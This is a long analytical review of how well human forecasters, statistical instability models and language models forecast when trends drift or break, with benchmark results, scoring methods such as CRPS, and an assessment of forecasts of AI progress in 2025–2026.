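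The 1988 forecasts were made before the end of the Cold War and could be checked after it, but they did not cover the breakup of the Soviet Union, which redrew more borders than any other change in those years. The breakup left nuclear warheads in Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The researchers could add those countries to their list only in 1997, after they had become states, so the 1988 group made no forecasts about them. The researchers also put the border questions only to the 1997 group, after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had already broken apart.

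Tetlock and colleagues attribute whatever predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". To see how much their results depended on the period, they rescored the forecasts under different histories. The specialists' lead would have grown slightly if Iran had acquired a bomb, but a nuclear war would have eliminated it. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. None were used, so the specialists scored better. Had any been used before 2007, the specialists' average score over the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85 and the others' 0.73, where lower is better.

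The 5% estimate may still have been right, because we see only one run of history and a 5% event fails to happen 19 times in 20. But the ranking of the two groups rested on a single outcome, and forecasters who expect the least trouble score best over a long quiet period.

The researchers also suspect that the best forecasters might be unusually likely to lose accuracy when conditions change, because they treat risk as constant. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance in five years, and assumes the risk stays the same, should give it 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, over 25 years. The nuclear specialists' answers came closest to this arithmetic, and most people raised their forecasts too little as the horizon grew. If the five-year risk doubles to 20% after the first five years, the true 25-year chance is 63%, so a forecast of 41% is 22 points too low and a forecast of 25% is 38 points too low. If the risk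 halves instead, the true chance is 27%, so the 25% forecast is nearly right and the 41% forecast is 14 points too high. Which forecaster is less accurate therefore depends on the direction of the change, and the study's data can't settle whether the researchers' suspicion is correct.

### Statistical models of political instability

Researchers have tested statistical models of political upheaval over longer periods than they have tested any group of human forecasters. *A global model for forecasting political instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) used data on countries worldwide from 1955 to 2003. Its simple model, with few variables, was more than 80% accurate at distinguishing, two years in advance, countries that became unstable from those that stayed stable. It worked for both civil wars and nonviolent collapses of democracy. The strongest warning sign was a partial democracy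 whose politics had split into hostile factions.

The 80% came partly from an out-of-sample test on 1995 to 2004, years not used to fit the model. Such tests are the standard protection against a model that merely fits the past. *The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth et al., 2019) measured the model's performance across different periods and found that it varied substantially. The model performed best in 1995 to 2004, the test decade, and relatively poorly in the years that followed.

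Bowlsby and colleagues found that the Arab uprisings, which began in Tunisia in December 2010, don't alone explain the decline. The uprisings broke out in autocracies, where a model that looks for factional partial democracies would give little warning. But the researchers found similar problems in a model of nonviolent uprisings, which Chenoweth had helped to build, and in a model of armed conflict. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time, and that successful prediction in one period is weak evidence for a theory about those causes.

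Instability is rare, so a single decade contains few cases and some of the variation must be chance. Finding the same problem in three models makes chance a less likely explanation, but only somewhat, because the models cover related events in overlapping years. It is more troubling that the peak coincided with the validation period. Political institutions may really have mattered most in the decade after the Cold War, or the researchers may have tried several versions of the model and ended up with one that suited the years they checked. Either way, someone who adopted the model in 2010 because of its published accuracy would have expected too much from it. Stock and Watson's economic indicators had the same defect.

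A model could become miscalibrated even if it sorted countries as well as before. Suppose it flags 80% of the countries that are about to become unstable and correctly clears 80% of the others. If 2% of countries are about to become unstable, then in 1,000 cases it gives 16 correct warnings and 196 false alarms, so about 8% of warnings are correct. If that share doubles to 4%, it gives 32 correct warnings and 192 false alarms, so about 14% are correct. The model's accuracy remains 80%, but a government that still treated a warning as an 8% risk would underestimate the risk by almost half.

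We can't tell from this how superforecasters would have done over the same decades. They read the news and can notice that a pattern has ended, while a fitted model keeps applying the old weights. But nobody has asked them the same two-year question about every country for fifty years, so a similar decline in their accuracy could easily go unnoticed.

### When the old pattern holds

Noticing that a pattern has ended helps forecasters only if they don't also see endings that haven't happened. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, futures markets swung against further rate rises, and superforecasters were right to ignore the swing. Good Judgment explains that the Fed had given no signal of a change, and describes resisting dramatic news as a discipline. The Fed raised rates 12 days after the bank failed and twice more by the end of July, so traders had mistaken a shock for a lasting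 change.

The company gives no probabilities for the episode. A comparable shock in 2008 had the opposite outcome. Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, and the Fed left its main rate at 2% the next day. A forecaster who was waiting for a signal would have seemed right for about three weeks, until the Fed made an emergency cut on October 8. By mid-December, the Fed had cut the rate almost to zero.

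A forecaster who habitually expects the old pattern to hold can therefore earn a good record without being well calibrated. Suppose a shock of this kind ends the pattern one time in five. A forecaster who always gives the pattern a 95% chance of surviving gets a Brier score of 0.0025 when it survives and 0.9025 when it doesn't, for an average of 0.18. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, who says 80%, scores 0.04 and 0.64, for a better average of 0.16. But the 95% forecaster scores better in four episodes out of five, and there is a 33% chance that the pattern will survive five episodes in a row, leaving the worse forecaster with the better record.

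## What happens to AI forecasts as conditions drift or trends break?

A language model, like a person, can earn a good forecasting record by assuming that old patterns will continue. Some researchers test for this weakness by asking the same model questions from successive years and tracking its accuracy as its training data age. Others show a model a trend that is about to end and score its forecast. Tests of gradual change mostly find a slow decline in accuracy, while tests of sudden breaks give conflicting results, even though the same researchers ran the main ones.

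### Five years of daily news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduces Daily Oracle, a benchmark of 31,510 questions that language models wrote from news articles published between January 2020 and December 2024. About half the questions are true/false, and the rest have four options. Eight models answered the questions without search. From the beginning to the end of the period, their average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true/false questions (a relative decline of 21.55%) and from 58.3% to 51.7% on multiple-choice questions (11.33%).

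The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, all of which developers have since replaced.

| Model | Training cutoff | True/false, 2020 | True/false, 2024 | Multiple choice, 2020 | Multiple choice, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 81.2 | 64.3 | 76.9 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 69.7 | 56.9 | 70.6 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 62.9 | 56.1 | 50.3 | 43.1 |
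| Gemma 2 2B | July 2024 | 58.7 | 55.8 | 47.9 | 43.3 |

Much of this decline reflects weaker recall rather than worse forecasting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could have read about anything that happened before April 2024, so its fall from 81% in 2020 to 74% in 2023 on true/false questions reflects thinner memory of recent events. GPT-3.5 had the earliest known cutoff, so it made real forecasts for the longest time. Its multiple-choice accuracy dropped from 50% in 2021 to 44% in 2022, the first full year after its cutoff, and was still 43% in 2024. Its true/false accuracy fell by about three points between 2022 and 2024. For this model, at least, losing access to the answers reduced accuracy more than becoming two years further out of date.

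Refusals also lowered some scores. Mixtral 8x7B ended at 36% on true/false questions, worse than guessing, because it often declined to answer and Dai and colleagues counted refusals as errors. They measured only accuracy, so the Daily Oracle results can't show whether the models stayed calibrated by becoming less confident as their accuracy fell.

Paleka and colleagues found a more basic problem. They trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any articles. It answered up to 80% correctly, more than any of the eight models scored on multiple choice in any year. (Their paper gives this figure for true/false questions in one place and for four-option questions in another.) Since the small model knew nothing about the events, it must have been picking up on the wording. For example, a language model wrote the wrong options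 after the right answer was fixed, so they may look less plausible.

These shortcuts make accuracy on Daily Oracle a poor measure of forecasting skill. They don't obviously explain the decline, because a model that exploited them should have done so in every year. In late 2024, Dai and colleagues switched to newer models for writing the questions, but accuracy had already been falling for years.

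### Why fresh news doesn't always help

Dai and colleagues also gave the models five articles per question, found by keyword search and published before the event. Mixtral did better with more recent articles, but its accuracy still declined over the years. Llama 3 8B sometimes did worse with old articles than with none. When the researchers supplied the article that contained the answer, accuracy reached about 90%, but for most models it still declined over time. The researchers suspect that the models' outdated knowledge of language and the world impaired even their reading comprehension.

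Search helped far more in the newer system that Alur and colleagues tested live, but more news doesn't always improve a forecast. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 150 questions about events from the first seven months of 2025. They asked each question both without news and with up to ten news extracts. With the news, accuracy averaged over the four models rose from 47% to 59% on finance, but fell from 63% to 49% on entertainment and from 68% to 58% on technology. Over all six subjects, it was 64% without news and 62% with it. Each subject had only 25 questions, so the changes for individual subjects are very uncertain.

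In two of their examples, models predicted breaks that didn't happen. Without news, one model correctly answered no when asked whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on June 13, reasoning that the index was near a ceiling with few trading days left. After reading about record highs, it answered yes. It also switched from a correct no to a wrong yes on whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, because it had read headlines from April and May describing such a rise as likely.

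Karkar and Chopra's Brier scores are less trustworthy than their accuracy figures. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had been consistent with its answers, the worst possible score would have been 0.34, since a right answer scores at most 0.25 and a wrong one at most 1. The model probably sometimes gave its confidence in its answer, which the scoring then treated as the probability of yes.

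A model's own memories can also mislead it. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon, 2026) tested four models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. For each forecasting question, the study found the ten most similar questions from 2023 and 2024 and checked whether the model remembered their outcomes. Each outcome the model misremembered was associated with a forecast error about 0.02 higher than one it remembered correctly but with some wrong details. Each outcome it didn't remember at all was associated with an error only about 0.007 higher. The study measured error partly as distance from market prices, and it can't show that the false memories caused the higher error. If they did, a model would forecast better with no memory of similar past events than with confident but false memories of them.

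### How quickly a test score goes stale

Thomas and colleagues found that a forecaster's latest yearly score was a better guide than an average of all earlier years. The error from relying on an old score rose steadily with the score's age, from one year to eight and from one month to 48, with no age at which scores suddenly stopped being useful. Large errors grew fastest. With monthly scores, using only the latest instead of the average cut the error by about a fifth, a smaller gain than with yearly scores.

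Whether performance improved or declined depended on the task. GPT-5.6 got better over time at answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 but worse at predicting which papers a scientific article would cite. On a benchmark of programming problems, using a year-old score instead of a month-old one to predict next month's score more than doubled the error.

Recent scores also helped testers choose between models. Methods that accounted for dates roughly halved how often a tester picked a model more than two percentage points worse than the best available. With monthly data, though, using only the latest score didn't improve the choice, because most models got better or worse together and their ranking changed little.

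Few of these tasks resemble forecasting. They include matching legal citations, rating the severity of software flaws and summarising medical papers. Testers can check the answers to these tasks immediately, but they must wait a year to score a one-year forecast, so a forecaster's latest score is less current.

A record of forecasts is also usually much smaller, which weakens the case for using only the latest part of it. Suppose each season has 100 independent questions, which gives the season's Brier score a standard error of about 0.02, and the forecaster's true score follows a random walk from season to season. If v is the variance of the measurement noise and d is the variance of one season's movement, the latest score predicts the next season's true score with an expected squared error of v + d, compared with v/5 + 2.2d for the average of the last five seasons. The latest score is better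 only when d is more than two-thirds of v, which here means that the true score typically moves by more than 0.016 a season. That is close to the 0.02 that separated GPT-4.5 from the superforecasters in 2025, so it is a large movement, but the movement after a sudden break could easily be larger.

### Scoring a numerical forecast

A forecaster can be right that a trend will continue but badly wrong about how far it will go. Merrill, Lee and Karger (May 2026) tested this in *Is Capability a Liability?* by asking up to 29 language models for numerical forecasts. For each quantity, a model gave five values, meant to have a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance, respectively, of being higher than the outcome. If the last value, the upper estimate, is calibrated, outcomes exceed it one time in ten.

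They scored the forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − I(z))² dz

F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to an outcome of z or lower. I(z) is 1 if the actual outcome was z or lower and 0 if it was higher. For any threshold z, the squared difference between F(z) and I(z) is the Brier score on the question "Will the outcome be z or lower?" The integral adds up these scores over every threshold. A lower CRPS is better, and it is in the same units as the outcome. If a forecast is a single number, its CRPS is the distance between that number and the outcome.

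Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance that an outbreak will end at 100 cases and a 10% chance that it will end at some higher number, and it ends at 100. The forecast's cumulative probability is off by 0.1 at every threshold between the two numbers. The CRPS squares this error, so it grows by 0.01 for each case by which the higher number exceeds 100.

| Higher number | Brier score on "More than 500 cases?" | CRPS |
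|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 10,100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,100 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The yes/no score is the same for a sensible forecast and an absurd one.

### A strategy game with a hidden future

Merrill and colleagues first tested the models on Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, June 2026) describes the set-up. The researchers stop a game at turn 60 and write a report of about 300 lines on its state and history. A model reads the report and forecasts quantities such as a civilization's number of cities, territory or treasury at seven later dates, from turn 90 to turn 270. The researchers then continue the game and score the forecasts. Because each game is new, no model can have memorised what happens.

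In one game, the Komi civilization's treasury grew from 50 to 261 gold over the first 60 turns, with the largest gain in the last five. Such growth seldom lasts. In 91% of the games, a treasury fell by more than 40% from its peak before the forecast date, and territory, population and the number of cities declined in 35–48% of games.

The researchers ranked 28 models by general ability, using an Epoch AI index that combines many standard benchmarks, and compared this with the models' ranking on the game. The rank correlation, which is +1 if the two orders match exactly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other, was +0.67 at turn 90, so more capable models tended to forecast better. By turn 270 it was −0.42, so they tended to forecast worse. The 95% interval for the second figure, −0.72 to −0.02, only just excludes zero.

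The reversal was strongest for treasuries (−0.46), the only one of these measures whose correlation is statistically significant by itself. It was weak for population and city counts (about −0.1), and the correlation was positive for the number of technologies, which can't fall. The overall result still held up in several checks. It was stronger among OpenAI's ten models alone, where differences between companies can't explain it, and it kept its sign whichever company the researchers left out.

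For nine of the models, the average error on numerical forecasts, adjusted for scale, was 4.8 times as large at turn 270 as at turn 90. Misreading the report doesn't explain the increase, because when Lee and colleagues asked the same nine models about the state of the game at turn 60, their answers were almost perfect.

### Epidemics with and without a trend to follow

A strategy game changes in many ways at once, so Merrill and colleagues built a simpler test from a standard epidemic model. Each day, new infections are proportional to the number of infected people times the share of the population still susceptible. Cases grow exponentially at first. Between day 70 and day 149, a public-health measure cuts transmission by 30–70%, and cases eventually peak and fall. The AI models were given only the first 60 numbers, weren't told what the numbers counted, and forecast up to 210 days ahead.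 Across 27 models, the rank correlation with ability was −0.62.

In the control series, which grew in a straight line and then dropped, the correlation was +0.61, and it was +0.70 when the drop was permanent. More capable models therefore did worse after breaks only when growth had been accelerating. Merrill and colleagues argue that these models recognise an exponential trend more reliably and follow it further, so their upper estimates end up much too high when the trend stops.

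They also compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, each before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. All four versions made forecasts by continuing the list of numbers. Assistant training made the 210-day forecast at least ten times worse on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger, but never on the straight-line series. The simulated populations had at most a million people, yet the larger assistant's average error was about 36 quadrillion infections a day, even after dropping the highest and lowest tenths of results.

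The test lacks a control group of series in which accelerating growth continues, so it favours forecasters who always expect a break. Suppose that half of all fast-growing series stop at 100 and half go on to 1,000, and nobody can tell in advance which will stop. A calibrated forecaster gives each outcome a 50% chance and has a CRPS of 225 either way. Someone who always forecasts 100 scores 0 when growth stops and 900 when it continues, for a worse average of 450. But on a test made up only of series that stopped, the second forecaster would score 0 and the calibrated one 225.

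Three of the four tests on real data have the same problem, because Merrill and colleagues chose them knowing that a break had occurred. They acknowledge that these tests therefore can't show how often models would fail in practice.

| Data | Longest forecast | Rank correlation with ability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 cases, 60 countries | 210 days | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices from the end of 2005, 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
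| Consumer prices in 12 hyperinflations | 48 months | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| US measles cases, 1928–1962 | 20 weeks | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

Measles is the most useful of the four. The researchers used all 1,339 combinations of US state and season with enough data before the vaccine arrived in 1963, whether or not the outbreak was severe. The models were given 12 weeks of case counts. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the correlation with ability was +0.64, and it crossed zero at about eight weeks ahead.

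Influenza showed no reversal. The correlation was +0.14 in recent US data and +0.22 in data from 1919 to 1951, neither distinguishable from zero. Merrill and colleagues had expected the problem only where growth is explosive, and they note that even the worst historical flu epidemics had much smaller peaks relative to the trend than the worst measles outbreaks. The flu results fit their account, but the historical test included only seven models and could hardly have detected an effect.

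### Does it help to know what the numbers mean?

Real forecasters know what they are predicting, whether measles cases or house prices. When Merrill and colleagues gave the models the country and starting date for the Covid-19 case data, the correlation went from −0.49 to +0.39. The models may have applied the general pattern that epidemics end, or they may have reproduced this one's course from their training data, since most were trained after 2020. Naming the city also removed the reversal for house prices. For measles, adding one sentence saying that the data described a communicable disease changed the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models that answered reliably.

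Naming the country made no difference to the hyperinflation forecasts, even though four models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 answers when the researchers asked what was happening to those economies at the time. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, wrote that currency reform might stabilise them, then continued, "But following the trend". Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. A general warning that the trend might not continue also left the correlations for Covid-19 and hyperinflation clearly negative, though it weakened the correlation for house prices.

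The evidence that a well-informed forecaster would have this problem therefore comes mainly from 12 hyperinflation episodes and from the strategy game, where the models had a full report to read.

Merrill and colleagues' results could also be questioned because most models were set to their lowest level of reasoning for the epidemic and real-data tests. When three of the most capable models were allowed to reason at length about 300 measles series, their errors at 16 and 20 weeks barely changed. In the strategy game, the reversal was stronger among the 11 models that did reason (−0.56), though with so few models this could be chance (p = 0.07). More reasoning therefore doesn't seem to fix the problem. But none of the models had a search tool, and the researchers didn't average several runs into one forecast or recalibrate it, as developers of AI forecasters do. The newest models tested, Claude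 Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer current.

### Why yes/no scores hid the failure

On yes/no questions about the same games, the more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. To check that the questions themselves weren't responsible, Merrill and colleagues used the numerical forecasts to calculate the probability that each outcome would be above a typical value. The more capable models again did better when scored on that probability alone (+0.50), but worse when scored with CRPS on the same quantities (−0.51). For measles, the researchers tried nine thresholds from low to high, and the more capable models did better at all of them.

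The table of outbreak forecasts above shows how this can happen. A model that recognises growth will rightly give a higher chance to "more than 500 cases", and its score on that question won't suffer if it also gives some chance to a million cases. ForecastBench's database questions, such as whether protests in a country will rise by at least 10%, also don't test how far above the threshold a model's forecasts extend. A system could do well on them and still give numerical ranges useless to a hospital deciding how many beds to prepare.

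### Better calibrated but less accurate

In Merrill and colleagues' figures, the more capable models had better calibrated upper estimates, although the researchers describe the result as miscalibration of those estimates. Outcomes should fall below the upper estimate 90% of the time. For the quantities in the game that often decline, they did so only 61% of the time at turn 270, averaged over all the models, and for measles 16 weeks ahead only 21% of the time. The upper estimates were therefore usually too low, and more capable models came closer to 90% in both tests by setting them higher (rank correlations of +0.53 and +0.54).

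Raising upper estimates can improve calibration and still increase the error, because CRPS also counts how far each estimate is from the outcome. The penalty for an upper estimate is 0.9 per unit of difference if the outcome is above it and 0.1 if the outcome is below it. If there are 1,000 cases, an upper estimate of 900 is too low and has a penalty of 90. An upper estimate of 10,000 is high enough, but its penalty is 900.

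According to Merrill and colleagues, the high estimates hurt accuracy most in ordinary seasons, when case numbers stayed near the middle of the forecast. That doesn't fit the measles data well. At 16 weeks, only 10% of outcomes were below the middle estimate, so the typical error was to forecast too few cases. A few enormous overestimates must have outweighed these underestimates in the averages. Three models, including o4-mini, had average errors above 100,000 cases, while three older Mistral models had errors of about 400. Leaving out the three Mistral models halves the correlation at 16 weeks, from −0.40 to −0.20, and it is no longer significant.

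The two kinds of error call for different precautions. Users can spot and discard a forecast of more cases than there are people, but it is harder to notice that plausible upper estimates are too low, even when outcomes exceed them four times in five.

### A later test with the opposite result

In November 2026, the same three researchers and a colleague published a larger version of the game test, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). It tested 24 models, including newer ones such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, on Freeciv and two other simulations. In Freeciv, more capable models now made better numerical forecasts, with a correlation of +0.59, and the correlation was positive at every date up to turn 210. In the May paper, it had been −0.36 at turn 210.

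The scoring method may account for part of the difference. In May, the researchers continued each game once and scored the forecasts against that single outcome. In November, they replayed each game 1,000 times from the same point with different random events, and scored the forecasts against the full distribution of outcomes. Under the November method, a forecast that allows for continued growth gets credit for the replays in which growth continues, even if growth stops in most of them. But the models, the games and the questions changed as well. The May result came from 55 games and the November one from eight, so neither establishes the direction of the relationship. Tests by other researchers would help, since the two papers share three authors and much of their method.

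In both papers, the models' upper estimates were generally too low. In Freeciv at turn 210, 55.8% of outcomes were above the models' 75% estimates, when only 25% should have been. For measles 20 weeks ahead, the figure was 82.3%, and all 28 models in that comparison missed in the same direction. In Freeciv, the models' 90% ranges contained between 22% and 77% of outcomes, depending on the model.

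The models also did much worse than a simple rule that took the current value and added the typical change seen in other games. The rule had an error of 0.07 on the November paper's scale, while the best model had 0.40. The rule has an unfair advantage because it draws on how other games developed, while the models saw only one report each. Most quantities in Freeciv grow quickly after turn 60, which the first 60 turns don't make obvious. But a forecaster facing a new regime is in the same position as the models, with a detailed account of the recent past and no experience of what usually comes next.

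The models made the opposite error on rare events, overestimating how likely they were. In a version of SimCity that runs without a player, Lee and colleagues asked about disasters and other events that happened in at most 5% of replays. These events happened in 1.5% of replays on average, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Some of this gap comes from selection, because the researchers picked questions that they knew had low true probabilities, and a forecaster who can't identify exactly which questions those are will be too high on average. More capable models overestimated by less.

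### When the forecaster learns of a change

A forecaster may learn through search that something has changed, but it still has to work out how much to adjust. Lee and colleagues tested this in Freeciv by asking models a question, revealing one true fact about what had happened since turn 60, and asking again. When the fact should have moved the probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86–94% of the time, but they were much worse at judging how far to move. Overall, their forecasts were no more accurate after they learned the fact, and only seven of the 24 models improved.

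Most of the error that remained after the models updated on a new fact came from their first forecasts. Their average squared distance from the true probability was still 0.119, while a forecaster who knew the right probability before the fact came out and then ignored the fact would have had 0.015. A model that misjudges how often things happen in its new surroundings therefore gains little from one piece of news.

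The models did better when researchers told them about a change and its size. In a simulated epidemic, Lee and colleagues gave them the disease's properties, the case counts up to day 20, and notice that on day 21 a quarter, half or nine-tenths of the population would receive a vaccine that cuts the risk of infection per exposure by 95%. All 23 models that answered every question forecast new infections better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine, and more capable models were more accurate (+0.67). This reverses the earlier result on epidemics, where the models saw only unlabelled numbers and had no warning of the intervention.

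Even so, in the version without a vaccine, only seven of the 24 models beat a forecast calculated from the standard epidemic equations and the information in the report alone. The test also covers just four simulated outbreaks. In a real epidemic, no one would tell the forecaster in advance how many people would accept the vaccine or how well it would work.

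## Do good general records carry over to forecasts of AI progress?

Forecasters with strong general records were making dated, scoreable predictions about AI before ChatGPT existed, so AI progress is one of the few fast technological changes where we can check whether skill at forecasting politics and economics carries over. Most of the evidence is about human forecasters, because AI forecasters caught up with them only in 2026.

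### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. It ended a month before ChatGPT's release. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate on them. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations and not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both easily beat educated members of the public.

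The questions about AI came out differently. The table shows how likely each group thought the results that AI systems went on to reach.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

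If these figures are the chances of a result at least that good, a calibrated forecaster should get a value of 20% or less about one time in five. The chance of four such values in a row would be about one in 600 if the questions were independent, but could be as high as one in five if one underlying trend drove all four. The actual chance is somewhere between, because the same new models raise scores on many benchmarks at once.

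The superforecasters expected too little progress in AI but too much on two climate technology questions. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the total was 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both, at $3.50 and 0.60 million tonnes. The superforecasters expected slower progress than the experts did on all of these questions, which made them more accurate on climate technology and less accurate on AI. A score that pools the two subjects therefore hides their large error on AI.

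Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 was close to zero.

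### Too low on benchmarks, too high on other measures

In 2019, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. He found the percentile of the community's forecast at which each outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, outcomes should be spread evenly across the percentiles, with a tenth of them below the 10th, and so on.

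He found no evidence of bias over all 69 questions, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. When he split the questions by subject, he found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. They had also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could easily be chance.

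The pooled result is also weaker than it sounds. Even with 69 independent outcomes, Prieto's test would detect only departures from an even spread of more than about 16 percentage points. He also found that when forecasts were too optimistic, the outcome was more likely to fall in the lowest tenth of the range than anywhere else in the lower half. If the forecasts were calibrated, only a fifth of those outcomes would fall in that tenth, so some of the ranges were probably too narrow as well as off-centre.

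Some of the overestimates look like bad luck. The largest misses on computing power came from a jump in the price of graphics chips, which Prieto attributes to supply problems after Covid-19 and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Neither lasted. Some measures also had little to do with AI, such as a ranking of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

The apparent direction of the bias can depend on when it is measured. Prieto cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak and inconclusive evidence of the opposite error, expecting faster progress than occurred. Anyone who had lowered their benchmark forecasts in response would probably have made them less accurate.

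### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest about where AI would be a year later. Most had heard of the survey through social media or the AI Digest's newsletter, and half expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the time | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
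|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
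| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, though one was too high. OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record to 24% while the survey was open, which made that benchmark easier for late respondents to forecast. The largest error was on revenue, which many respondents expected to double or triple in a year. That was a normal extrapolation for a fast-growing industry, but revenue grew almost fivefold. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than the other respondents.

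Forecasts for 2026 were worse, although they came from more carefully chosen people. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. The writer Benjamin Todd, a panellist, compared the panel's forecasts and his own with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

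In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. The score was 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the average, but AI reached 53% a year before that. Most panellists expected AI to be able to complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a skilled person three hours at the end of 2026. It passed that level in April. Superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July.

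Oddly, newsletter readers' forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right a year ahead, while a panel chosen for expertise and forecasting skill was too low for 2026 even though it answered more than half a year later. The reason Todd gives for his own errors may also explain much of the panel's. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a reasonable hedge. The faster trend continued, so the hedge made his forecasts too low on almost every question at once.

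### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the others that year.

On September 8, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that in these equations, quantities such as the fluid's speed can sometimes grow without limit. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours at an estimated cost of at least $10 million. By early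 December, Daily Baltic was reporting AI-assisted solutions to several of the prize problems.

AI researchers had been no better at forecasting this. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027.

The 5% is close to the historical rate of one solution in 26 years, or about 4% a year, before any allowance for AI. The forecasters may not have reached it that way, but one superforecaster has described using such a base rate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland notes that these problems have existed for about a century on average and that only one has been solved. He says the biggest influence on his forecast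 was a remark in early 2025 by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that his company might be a year and a half from solving one. Mayland thought other panellists had given the remark too little weight. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, though a different company solved one. Forecasters are usually right to discount what executives say about their own products, but for AI in these two years doing so made forecasts less accurate. Todd found company leaders only slightly too optimistic.

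Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that people who practise on short-term questions learn that things change more slowly than they expect, and that this lesson could mislead them over longer periods. The Millennium forecast shows that expecting slow change can also mislead forecasters within a few months, if change is fast enough.

### What the question asked

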